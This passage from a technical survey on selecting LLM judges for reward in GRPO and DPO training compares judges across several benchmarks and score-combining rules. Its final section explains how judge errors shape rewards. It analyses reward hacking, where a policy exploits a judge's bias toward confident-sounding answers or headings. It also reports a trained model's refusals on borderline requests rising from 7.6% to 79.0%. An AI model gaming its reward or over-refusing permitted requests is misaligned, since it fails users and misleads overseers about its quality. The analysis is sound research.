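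Rankings also seem to hold across subjects when the task stays the same. In *RankJudge*'s tests on pairs of conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and GPT-5.5 second in machine learning, biomedicine and finance.

### Newer models

Several comparisons include models released after Norman and colleagues' tests. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives two scores for each judge on each benchmark, and the table below uses the first:

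| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | Arena-Expert | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5 | 83.6 | 94.4 | 59.0 | 78.6 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 90.9 | 80.1 | 93.5 | 63.3 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89.6 | 78.3 | 88.9 | 62.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 | 81.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 88.3 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 62.6 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 | 62.6 | 89.4 | 61.9 | 77.0 |

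Kimi-K3 ranks first of these six on JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which mostly test correctness, but last on Arena-Expert, which uses human votes. So newer models still show the split between correctness and preference. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The JudgeBench scores are all multiples of 1/154, which suggests the test had only 154 pairs. Kimi-K3's lead over Gemma-4-26B-A4B would then be six pairs.

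However, the choice between frontier judges hardly matters when they can compare each answer with a known solution. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of human-written puzzles, had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same 1,540 answers this way. Each pair of judges agreed on 95% to 97%, and swapping the judge changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points. Open-ended training tasks usually have no known solution, so the choice matters more for them.

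### Benchmarks test different skills

The simplest explanation for the rank changes is that a judge needs different skills on different benchmarks. It often has to work out the answer to choose between two solutions to a competition problem in JudgeBench, while it has to share the expert's taste to agree with a vote in MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 84% of the MT-Bench votes (excluding ties) but only 66% of the JudgeBench labels. The high correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench also fits this explanation, since most of the bad answers in RewardBench have a verifiable fault.

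Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, provides another test by scoring two sizes of the same model family, along with a reward model:

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 67.5% | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 61.5% |
| Gain from size | 9.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 92.3% | 76.4% |

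The larger Qwen model gains 9.0 points on RewardBench and almost nothing on JudgeBench. One likely reason is that each judge could write at most 64 tokens, which is too few to work through a hard problem. Under that limit, a larger model may be no better than a small one at checking a difficult proof. Norman and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Five older models, from Qwen 3 8B to GPT-4o, all scored between 64.5% and 67.6% on JudgeBench but ranked from 5th to 20th on MT-Bench.

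The JudgeBench result is also uncertain. Nandakishore used 70% of each benchmark for the final test, or about 245 JudgeBench pairs. If the two models gave different verdicts on 20% of those pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −5 to +6 points, so the true gain could be as large as the one on RM-Bench.

Nandakishore chose the reward model because it had the best RewardBench 2 score of any open reward model of its type with up to 8 billion parameters. It beats Qwen3-32B by 11 to 20 points on RewardBench 2 and the other three benchmarks, so a judge with a clear lead on one benchmark can also lead on others.

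A more demanding task can reorder judges even when the labels are objective. In *RankJudge*, a judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the turn that contains the flaw and the type of flaw. GPT-oss 120B ranked 20th of 21 on this task, although it ranked third of 21 on RewardBench in Norman and colleagues' study. For the eight judges that appear in both studies, the *RankJudge* order correlates at 0.52 with the order on MT-Bench, 0.38 with JudgeBench and 0.33 with RewardBench. These figures are rough because there are only eight judges, but none of the three benchmarks seems to predict *RankJudge* results well.

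Even within a single benchmark, the judge with the highest overall score can be worse than others at a particular skill. On a hard part of JudgeREVA that Li and colleagues built without reference to the judges' errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall, at 76%, but detected only 37% of missing conditions. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth overall and detected 57%. Only 30 items tested this skill, so the difference could be due to chance. A developer training a model for medical or legal questions would still do well to test it separately, because omitting a condition can make otherwise good advice dangerous.

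### Close scores exaggerate rank changes

Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. The 21 kappas span 13.5 points on MT-Bench, 60.4 on JudgeBench and 28.1 on RewardBench. On MT-Bench, the 13 judges from Llama 3.3 70B in 5th place to MiniMax M2.7 in 17th are within 3.5 points of each other, so Llama's fifth place means very little. Its weakness on JudgeBench is real, because MiniMax is 43 points ahead of it there.

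To see how much of the disagreement is noise, it helps to correlate the kappas themselves, not the ranks. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench is 0.66, which is already higher than the rank correlation of 0.50. Sampling error lowers it, and a standard correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{\text{SE}^2}{\text{SD}^2}$$

where SE is the standard error of one judge's score and SD is the standard deviation of the scores across judges. If about a fifth of the MT-Bench labels are ties, a judge's kappa there has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with a standard deviation of 3.4. This gives $R \approx 0.78$. For JudgeBench the standard error is larger, at 4.4 points, but the standard deviation is 18.9, so $R \approx 0.95$.

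The corrected correlation is about 0.77. The same correction raises the correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench from 0.84 to about 0.88. Noise therefore explains some of the difference between MT-Bench and the others, but probably less than half. The calculation may overstate the effect of noise, because all the judges judged the same pairs and so share some sampling error.

When scores are nearly tied, a judge's rank also depends on the choice of statistic. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks 13th on MT-Bench by kappa but 6th by agreement without ties, with both computed from the same verdicts.

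### Tuning towards known benchmarks

If developers tune a model towards one benchmark, its score there will be too high relative to its scores elsewhere. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that existing reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The gap may partly reflect such tuning, but RewardBench 2 is also harder by design, with four answers to most prompts instead of two.

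Nandakishore also split the RewardBench 2 items into pairs, which lets us separate the two effects. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B fell from 97.6% on RewardBench to 87.6% on RewardBench 2, but scored 95.0% on the pairs, so about three quarters of the fall came from the number of answers per item. The two Qwen chat models also scored higher on the pairs, rising from 67.5% to 75.8% and from 73.2% to 82.7%. For these models, the format therefore explains most of the drop, and tuning can explain little of it.

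A more worrying result comes from *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tested how well judges could rank several answers by how closely they followed instructions, and measured agreement with the correct order by Kendall's tau. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, a reward model released alongside RewardBench 2, scored 0.124, equivalent to ordering about 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Three other specialised reward models scored between 0.04 and 0.052. These low scores could mean that the models had learned patterns specific to familiar benchmarks, or just that their training data contained few detailed instructions.

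Tuning to a benchmark explains little of why the judges' order changes between benchmarks in Norman and colleagues' study. If only some developers had tuned their chat models to RewardBench, its ranking should differ sharply from JudgeBench's, but those two rankings are the most similar of the three.

### Prompts, formats and the source of the answers

Norman and colleagues used one comparison prompt throughout, so differences in prompt wording can't explain why judges changed rank between benchmarks. Reasoning settings may explain some of the changes. To keep conditions similar, they turned reasoning off or limited it for most models that have it, but their configuration table lists no such setting for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B, which both reason by default. These two rose 12 and 6 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, where reasoning should help most. DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning off,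 fell 10. Reasoning settings don't explain every change, though, because Claude Haiku 4.5 rose 8 places without extended reasoning.

In *RankJudge*, judges normally compared two conversations, but in a second test they rated each conversation separately from 1 to 10. The rankings of judges from the two formats had a correlation of 0.81. This difference matters for GRPO training that uses separate scores, because most benchmark results come from comparisons. A developer may want to rerun at least one benchmark with the format and reasoning settings of the planned training run.

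A judge's rank can also depend on which model wrote the answers. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations for the published *RankJudge* ranking and came second. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to 7th and Opus rose from 11th to 3rd. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. In this test, judges seem to do better on text they wrote themselves, although Tan and colleagues found the opposite on JudgeBench. The results may differ because the writer planted the flaws on purpose in *RankJudge*, whereas the errors in JudgeBench were the writer's own mistakes.

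### Does skill at answering predict skill at judging?

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) found in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* that how well a model answers questions predicts how well it judges, at least across a wide range of models. This is convenient because many more benchmarks measure answering than judging. They ranked 15 models twice, once by how often GPT-4o preferred the models' answers to a baseline's and once by how often the models agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on other models' answers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 on the everyday requests in AlpacaEval and 0.97 on the more technical prompts in Arena-Hard.

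These correlations probably overstate how well one ranking would predict the other for someone choosing a training judge. GPT-4o's verdicts were the reference for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences would do well on both. The study also dropped every comparison on which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the answers were swapped. This filter removed 58% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 51% of the Arena-Hard ones, and the correlations were much lower without it. The remaining comparisons were presumably the easy ones, whereas rollouts from a single policy are often close in quality.

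Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, reached a more sceptical conclusion after testing 11 judges on 21 tasks. Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges. But the link was weak on individual questions. Lin and colleagues measured it with a partial correlation:

$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\, r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

$G$ records whether the judge can answer the question itself, $J$ whether its verdict is right, and $A$ whether the answer under review is correct. The partial correlation between $G$ and $J$ holds $A$ fixed because judges tend to approve answers, which makes them look accurate on easy questions, where most answers are correct. Mistral Large 2, for example, called answers correct about 22 percentage points more often than they were. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge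 and dataset, and it never reached 0.5.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both suggest that models that answer questions better are also better judges on average, which is what a developer choosing between models needs to know. The link is weak on single questions, so a judge that can solve a problem may still approve a wrong solution to it.

Among strong models, however, scores on answering benchmarks are on average only loosely related to skill at judging. In *RankJudge*, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four rewritten prompts failed to close the gap. It also did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, perhaps because it controls how long it thinks and often stopped early. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared models' performance as safety judges with their scores on general benchmarks. Knowledge scores correlated with judging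 performance at an average of 0.62 on one dataset and 0.68 on another, but instruction-following scores had no significant correlation. The best judge also differed between Arabic, French, Japanese and Korean. Answering benchmarks are therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist of judges, but not for making the final choice.

A developer can strengthen the link by having the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as a reference. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, this raised the partial correlations by about 0.35 on average. The method also carries the judge's mistakes into its verdicts. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it improved judging only for models that could answer more than half of the questions correctly.

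## Should the highest single score decide, or steadiness across benchmarks?

A developer training a policy on one narrow task should usually pick the judge with the highest score on the benchmark closest to that task. For a general assistant, a judge that does well on every benchmark is normally the safer choice, and it may score only slightly lower on the benchmark where another judge leads. But there are several ways to measure steadiness, and the steadiest judge can depend on which one is used.

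### Rules for combining scores

Let $s_{jb}$ be the score of judge $j$ on benchmark $b$, and let $B$ be the number of benchmarks. The same formulas apply to categories within a benchmark.

The simplest rule is to take the benchmark nearest the training task, $b^*$, and pick the judge with the highest score on it, $s_{jb^*}$. The benchmark should resemble the task in its answers as well as its subjects. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges were about 200% more inconsistent when the candidate answers were closer in quality. Rollouts from a single policy are often close in quality, so a benchmark whose answers contain obvious mistakes may be a poor guide to how well a judge scores them.

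A single score also leaves more room for luck. If twelve equally good judges took the same benchmark and their errors were independent, the top score would on average be about 1.6 standard errors too high. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this problem:

$$\bar{s}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} s_{jb}$$

The plain average suits a developer whose prompts are varied and whose benchmarks have a similar spread of scores. It counts a point on one benchmark the same as a point on any other. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) criticises this equal treatment because tasks differ in difficulty and subject, and it proposes eight ranking-based alternatives.

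Standardising the scores puts the benchmarks on a common scale:

$$\bar{z}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} \frac{s_{jb} - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

Here $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' scores on benchmark $b$. Averaging each judge's ranks has a similar effect but discards the size of the gaps between scores. Both methods are useful when the benchmarks report different quantities, such as accuracy and Elo rating, which a plain average can't sensibly combine.

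The drawback is that the result depends on which other judges are compared. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare benchmarks to elections in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting systems, to benchmarks that combine rankings. It implies that the order of two models can depend on how the tasks rank other models, unless one task decides everything or the benchmark gives up some other basic property. They also tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks disagreed, the more easily irrelevant changes could reorder the models.

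A floor rules out any judge that falls below a minimum $f_b$ on some benchmark or category. The developer then picks the best of the remaining judges by another rule:

$$\text{keep judge } j \text{ only if } s_{jb} \geq f_b \text{ for every } b$$

Requiring a minimum score in each area makes sense when strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. A judge that is excellent at mathematics but close to guessing on safety would still give nearly random rewards on safety prompts. The minimum should allow for sampling error. On RewardBench 2's 160 prompts for precise instruction following, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a judge that scores 48% hasn't clearly missed a minimum of 50%.

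Another approach is to look at how far each judge falls behind the best candidate on each benchmark, and choose the judge whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$j^* = \arg\min_j \; \max_b \left( \max_k s_{kb} - s_{jb} \right)$$

Minimax regret selects the judge whose largest shortfall from the best score on any benchmark is smallest. It suits a team that wants one judge for several future training runs and doesn't yet know what the prompts will be. Like the plain average, it gives the most influence to benchmarks with widely spread scores.

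If the developer does know the prompts, the average can use weights that match them:

$$\bar{s}^{\,w}_j = \sum_b w_b \, s_{jb}, \qquad \sum_b w_b = 1$$

where $w_b$ is the share of training prompts that resemble benchmark or category $b$. This is probably the best default for a training run with a known mix of prompts. The share of prompts is only a starting point, since a developer may care more about safety than its share suggests. *JudgeProfile* recommends that judge training and evaluation state which attributes take priority and how to resolve trade-offs between them, which also makes a judge's behaviour easier to audit.

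### When to choose a specialist

A specialist judge leads on the skill a training run needs, even if its average is lower. In Malik and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, at 84.1%, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on mathematics, Gemini scored 89.8% and Skywork scored 77.6%. That gap of 12.2 points is more than three standard errors, so of these two, a developer training a policy to explain mathematics should prefer Gemini.

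The case for a specialist judge is strongest when nearly all the training prompts are within its specialty and its lead is larger than sampling error. The developer should also have another way to notice if the policy gets worse at things the specialist judges badly. For example, a judge chosen only for mathematics might reward explanations that are correct but unreadable.

For some tasks, no public benchmark is similar enough to guide the choice of judge. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared language-model judges with human panels on marketing ideas, and the rank correlation was typically 0.35 or lower, varying by judge and type of prompt. A high score on JudgeBench would therefore be a poor reason to trust a judge with advertising slogans. Instead, a developer can have experts label a few hundred pairs of the policy's own answers. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate near 80% has a standard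 error of about 2.8 points, small enough to rule out clearly worse judges.

Fine-tuning can also produce a specialist judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that most specialised fine-tuning made judges more consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

A mixed training run can use different specialist judges for different prompts. DPO and GRPO only compare answers to the same prompt, so the judges don't need to score on the same scale, as long as one judge scores all the answers to a given prompt.

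### Twelve judges for at most $1 per million tokens

Norman and colleagues list the April 2026 price of each judge they tested. Twelve of the 21 cost no more than $1 per million input tokens, and the table shows seven of those twelve. The last four columns are calculated from the published kappas, with means, standard deviations and ranks taken over all twelve.

| Judge | Input price | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Plain average | Standardised average | Average rank | Largest shortfall |
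|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 | 0.685 | 1.04 | 2.3 | 0.025 |
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 | 0.669 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.045 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $1.00 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.660 | 0.52 | 5.3 | 0.056 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.873 | 0.654 | 0.60 | 4.3 | 0.067 |
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | 0.442 | 0.596 | 0.838 | 0.625 | 0.42 | 4.3 | 0.124 |
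| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.56 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 | 0.619 | 0.77 | 4.7 | 0.175 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.90 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.506 | −0.24 | 8.0 | 0.437 |

A developer who looked only at MT-Bench would pick DeepSeek V3.2, which scores 2.5 points of kappa higher than Kimi K2.5. But Kimi K2.5 scores 17.5 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on JudgeBench and 4.7 points higher on RewardBench. Kimi K2.5 also has the best plain average, standardised average and average rank, and its largest shortfall is smaller than any other model's.

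Kimi's 2.5-point deficit in kappa on MT-Bench may not be real, since each judge's kappa has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Kimi is also slightly ahead of DeepSeek there in raw agreement without ties, at 84.6% to 84.5%. On JudgeBench, Kimi leads by 7.3 points in raw agreement, or about 26 of the 350 pairs, which is unlikely to be luck. This example shows why Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.

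A cautious developer might pick the judge with the highest minimum kappa, which would still be DeepSeek, at 0.486. But this rule mostly repeats the MT-Bench ranking, because kappas on MT-Bench are low for all the judges and are the lowest of the three benchmarks for eight of the twelve. Measuring each judge's shortfall from the best candidate avoids this by comparing judges on the same benchmark.

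### How the plain average favours JudgeBench

The plain average weights the three benchmarks equally, but JudgeBench affects the ranking most because its scores vary most. Among the twelve judges, the standard deviation of kappa is 2.9 points on MT-Bench, 16.0 on JudgeBench and 8.5 on RewardBench. A judge one standard deviation above the mean on JudgeBench gains 5.3 points in its plain average, compared with 1.0 point for the same relative lead on MT-Bench.

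Taking the plain average is equivalent to weighting the standardised scores 58% for JudgeBench, 31% for RewardBench and 11% for MT-Bench. DeepSeek's best result is on MT-Bench, so it ranks sixth of the twelve on the plain average but second on the average of standardised scores.

Standardising isn't clearly fairer, though. A benchmark may have a narrow spread because the judges are about equally good at the task, in which case standardising would make trivial differences look large. It also magnifies sampling error, which makes up a larger share of the differences between judges on MT-Bench than on JudgeBench.

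On the other hand, noisy labels can narrow the spread of scores. Zhang and Hardt point out that adding random labels to a task brings all the scores closer together without changing which models are better at it, so the task has less influence on a plain average. MT-Bench's labels come from experts who often disagree, so the true differences between judges may be larger than its scores suggest.

It helps to ask how much weight MT-Bench would need before DeepSeek overtook Kimi. With only MT-Bench and JudgeBench in the average, the condition is

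$$2.5\,w > 17.5\,(1-w)$$

which gives $w > 87.5\%$. With standardised scores, the threshold falls to about 56%. A developer whose prompts are evenly split between open-ended chat and questions with right answers should choose Kimi either way. If nearly all of the prompts are open-ended chat, DeepSeek has a reasonable claim, though its lead there is small.

These results also show that a judge's average rank depends on the other candidates. Among the twelve judges, GLM-5 has a slightly better average rank than DeepSeek, 4.3 versus 4.7. When the nine more expensive judges are added, DeepSeek moves ahead, 9.3 versus 10.3, although neither judge's scores have changed. Several of the added judges score below DeepSeek but above GLM-5 on MT-Bench, which worsens GLM-5's average rank. The plain average score doesn't have this problem, because adding a judge doesn't change the other judges' averages.

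Price could still change the choice. GPT-oss 120B costs a quarter as much as Kimi per input token, and its plain average is only 1.5 points lower. Norman and colleagues turned Kimi's reasoning off, so a developer who plans to let the judge reason should test it again. The developer should also include the price of output tokens, which is $3.00 per million for Kimi and $0.60 for GPT-oss.

### The Apertus 1.5 comparison

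Xu and colleagues had a similar choice when they needed a judge for the online stage of Apertus 1.5. They compared Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had scored the offline data, with two smaller, newer models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model, and Qwen3.6-27B, which is dense. All three rated answers on helpfulness alone. The table shows their accuracy in percent, and the row without Ties is recalculated from the other categories:

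| Test | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **JudgeBench average** | 77.5 | 84.0 | 79.1 |
| **RewardBench 2 average** | 76.1 | 76.5 | 65.5 |
| RewardBench 2 average without Ties | 76.1 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| RewardBench 2: Ties | 76.0 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| RewardBench 2: Factuality | 80.4 | 77.9 | 68.0 |
| RewardBench 2: Focus | 87.5 | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| RewardBench 2: Mathematics | 74.9 | 75.4 | 71.0 |
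| RewardBench 2: Precise instruction following | 43.1 | 45.6 | 41.2 |
| RewardBench 2: Safety | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| **RM-Bench average** | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.1 |
| RM-Bench: Hard | 67.9 | 80.9 | 69.2 |
| RM-Bench: Normal | 81.7 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| RM-Bench: Easy | 88.5 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

On JudgeBench, the 35-billion-parameter model beats the 235-billion-parameter model by 1.6 points, but the category scores imply that this lead comes from only 6 of the 350 pairs. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model scores 10.6 points lower, and about half of that gap comes from the Ties category, where it scored 44.0% against the larger model's 76.0%.

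Ties has only 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, but it was quite relevant to this training run. The online stage paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring rollouts for every prompt, even when all of them were equally good, so the policy would learn any arbitrary preferences the judge had. A floor of 60% on Ties would rule out the 35-billion-parameter model, which also scores lower than the larger model in every other RewardBench 2 category.

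Qwen3.6-27B has the highest average on all three benchmarks, so it ranks first by plain average, average rank and largest shortfall. On JudgeBench, it leads the 235-billion-parameter model by 23 pairs. On RM-Bench, it leads mainly because it scores 13 points higher on the Hard comparisons. It scores 3.1 points lower on the Easy ones, where a preference for elaborate answers helps. It therefore seems less likely to reward a policy for adding headings and length.

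The result on RewardBench 2 is much less clear. The 27-billion-parameter model officially leads by 0.4 points, which sampling error could easily explain. The 235-billion-parameter model leads by 1.7 points in the average of the five categories other than Ties, but sampling error could explain that gap too. With Ties included, the larger model would lead by about 2.1 points if every prompt counted equally. Its 6.1-point lead on Focus is probably real.

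The larger model also scores higher on this benchmark when the weights match the mix of training prompts. Xu and colleagues' prompts were about 15% precise instruction following, 11% mathematics, 11% safety, 14% science and 17% code, and the remaining third was mostly chat and general requests. This weighting uses Factuality for science and Focus for the remaining third, and omits code, which RewardBench 2 doesn't test separately. The 235-billion-parameter model scores 77.7% and the 27-billion-parameter model 75.0%. The matching is rough, and the result depends heavily on Focus, which gets 40% of the weight.

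On the other two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, Qwen3.6-27B is ahead in every subject, so no weighting of the subjects would change the order. Together, the scores support Xu and colleagues' choice, especially since the smaller model also needed less hardware, but they don't show that it is the better judge for every kind of prompt.

None of the three models did well on precise instruction following, which made up about 15% of the training prompts. The best score was 45.6%, compared with 25% for guessing, so switching among them would not solve the problem. A program can check many of these instructions, and Xu and colleagues used such checks in an earlier stage of training. Using them again where possible would probably have improved the rewards more than any choice among the three judges.

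### Limits of the Apertus comparison

The comparison doesn't show whether dense models make better judges than mixture-of-experts models, because the three candidates also differ in generation, total size and active parameters. On JudgeBench they rank by generation, newest first. On RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench they rank by active parameters (3, 22 and 27 billion). With only three models, either pattern could be a coincidence. A cleaner test would compare Qwen3.6-27B with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same generation, which Xu and colleagues used as a fallback judge in another experiment.

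A judge's scores also depend on the rubric. When the 235-billion-parameter model rated truthfulness instead of helpfulness, its score rose from 76.0% to 86.5% on Ties and from 67.9% to 80.4% on the Hard comparisons. Both are within a point of Qwen3.6-27B's scores for helpfulness. Its score on Focus fell from 87.5% to 76.2%, so truthfulness wasn't a better rubric overall. But a good part of the difference between these two judges seems to come from how each interprets the word "helpful", and a developer could change that by rewriting the prompt.

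The most important gap is that Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy with each judge and compare the results. The smaller Apertus model improved from 49.3% to 54.8% on their development benchmarks after training with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. This shows the judge was useful, but another might have done better or worse.

The same training also raised the smaller model's refusal rate from 7.6% to 79.0% on a set of borderline requests, some of which deserve a refusal. The judge benchmarks did not predict this side effect. Qwen3.6-27B had scored 93.7% on RM-Bench's safety items, which include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The judge, the prompts or the training method may have caused the change, and only a run with a different judge could separate these explanations.

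## How faithful must each verdict be to serve as a reward?

A judge can be wrong fairly often and still train a policy well. The effect of its errors depends on whether they change how a rollout compares with the others for the same prompt, and whether they consistently favour the same kind of answer.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose rollout $i$ has a true quality $q_i$, by the standard the developer cares about, and the judge gives it the reward

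$$r_i = q_i + b + e_i$$

Here $b$ is an error that the judge makes on every rollout for the prompt, and $e_i$ is an error on this rollout alone. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves

$$r_i - \bar{r} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + (e_i - \bar{e})$$

The shared error $b$ cancels even if it differs between prompts, so a judge can be harsh on poems and lenient on code without affecting the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in scale, so a judge that squeezes its scores evenly into the range from 3 to 4 produces the same advantages as one that uses the full range from 1 to 5. DPO tolerates even more error, because it uses only the judge's choice of the best and worst rollouts.

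Errors on single rollouts don't cancel. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that they can flip the sign of an advantage when they are about as large as the true differences, so that training discourages a good rollout. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a rollout one standard deviation above its group's mean quality gets a positive advantage with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_e\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

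where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of true quality in the group, $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the errors, $G$ is the number of rollouts and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A calculation for eight rollouts gives 98% when the errors are half as large as the differences in quality, 86% when they are equally large, and 70% when they are twice as large. The closer the rollouts are in quality, the more harm an error of a given size does.

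### True-or-false verdicts

When a judge can only pass or fail a rollout, two rates describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good rollouts that it passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad rollouts that it passes. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the average rewards are

$$E[r \mid \text{good}] = \text{TPR}, \qquad E[r \mid \text{bad}] = \text{FPR}$$

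The expected reward gap between a good and a bad rollout is TPR − FPR, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good rollouts and 20% of bad ones. Good rollouts earn 0.9 on average and bad ones earn 0.2, so the gap is 0.7, which is 30% smaller than with a perfect judge. The judge also in effect adds 0.2 to every rollout's reward, but this cancels within the group.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the gap in advantage becomes

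$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's pass-or-fail rewards. The table applies this formula to the example judge:

| Good rollouts | Rollouts the judge passes | Gap with a perfect judge | Gap with this judge | Share of the gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 50% | 55% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 83% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |

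This judge loses the most signal when good rollouts are rare. If only 10% are good, two-thirds of the rollouts it passes are bad. A stricter judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 has the same $J$, but its gap in the first row would be 1.86. False positives therefore do more damage than false negatives on tasks where the policy rarely succeeds.

If $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing on average, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to prefer bad answers. Accuracy can hide this problem. A judge that passes every rollout is 90% accurate when 90% of them are good, but its $J$ is zero.

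*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a small, balanced set of labelled answers and adjusts the rewards to compensate. With one reward model, the correction raised one small policy's accuracy on programming problems from 9.01% to 10.50% and another's from 8.55% to 8.68%. The gains are modest, but measuring the error rates is useful in itself and takes fairly few labels. With 100 good and 100 bad rollouts, an estimated $J$ of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05.

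### Random and systematic errors

The formula for $J$ treats all bad rollouts alike. Suppose instead that a fifth of the bad rollouts sound confident, and that the judge passes 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Its overall FPR is still 20%, but sounding confident earns bad rollouts more reward on average, so the policy can learn to do it. If every bad rollout eventually sounds confident, the FPR rises to 60% and $J$ falls from 0.7 to 0.3, although the judge hasn't changed. This is reward hacking, where the policy raises its reward without improving by the intended standard.

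A systematic preference doesn't have to be large to have this effect. For example, a judge might add 0.2 points for headings when half of the eight rollouts for each prompt have them and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.7. Within one group, chance produces a difference of about 0.5 points between rollouts with and without headings, so the bonus is barely noticeable. Averaged over a batch of 256 prompts, the chance difference shrinks to about 0.03 points, and the bonus is more than six times as large.

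Random errors mostly average out over a batch, because they raise the scores of responses with headings in one group and lower them in the next. They still slow learning and weaken the pairs that DPO uses. If random error is as large as the spread of true quality, the quality gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring rollouts is on average about 71% of what it would be with a perfect judge.

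Two judges with the same benchmark accuracy can have very different systematic preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in all of them except Skywork. The paper recommends measuring such preferences directly, because accuracy against human choices can hide them.

### Position bias and repeatability

Asking a judge the same question again reveals only the errors that change from call to call. Norman and colleagues ran judges three to five times on the same pairs at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely token. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when all the verdicts match. They also showed each pair in both orders to measure position bias and the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after a swap. The table shows seven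 of the judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench repeatability | MT-Bench position bias | MT-Bench flip rate | JudgeBench repeatability | JudgeBench flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
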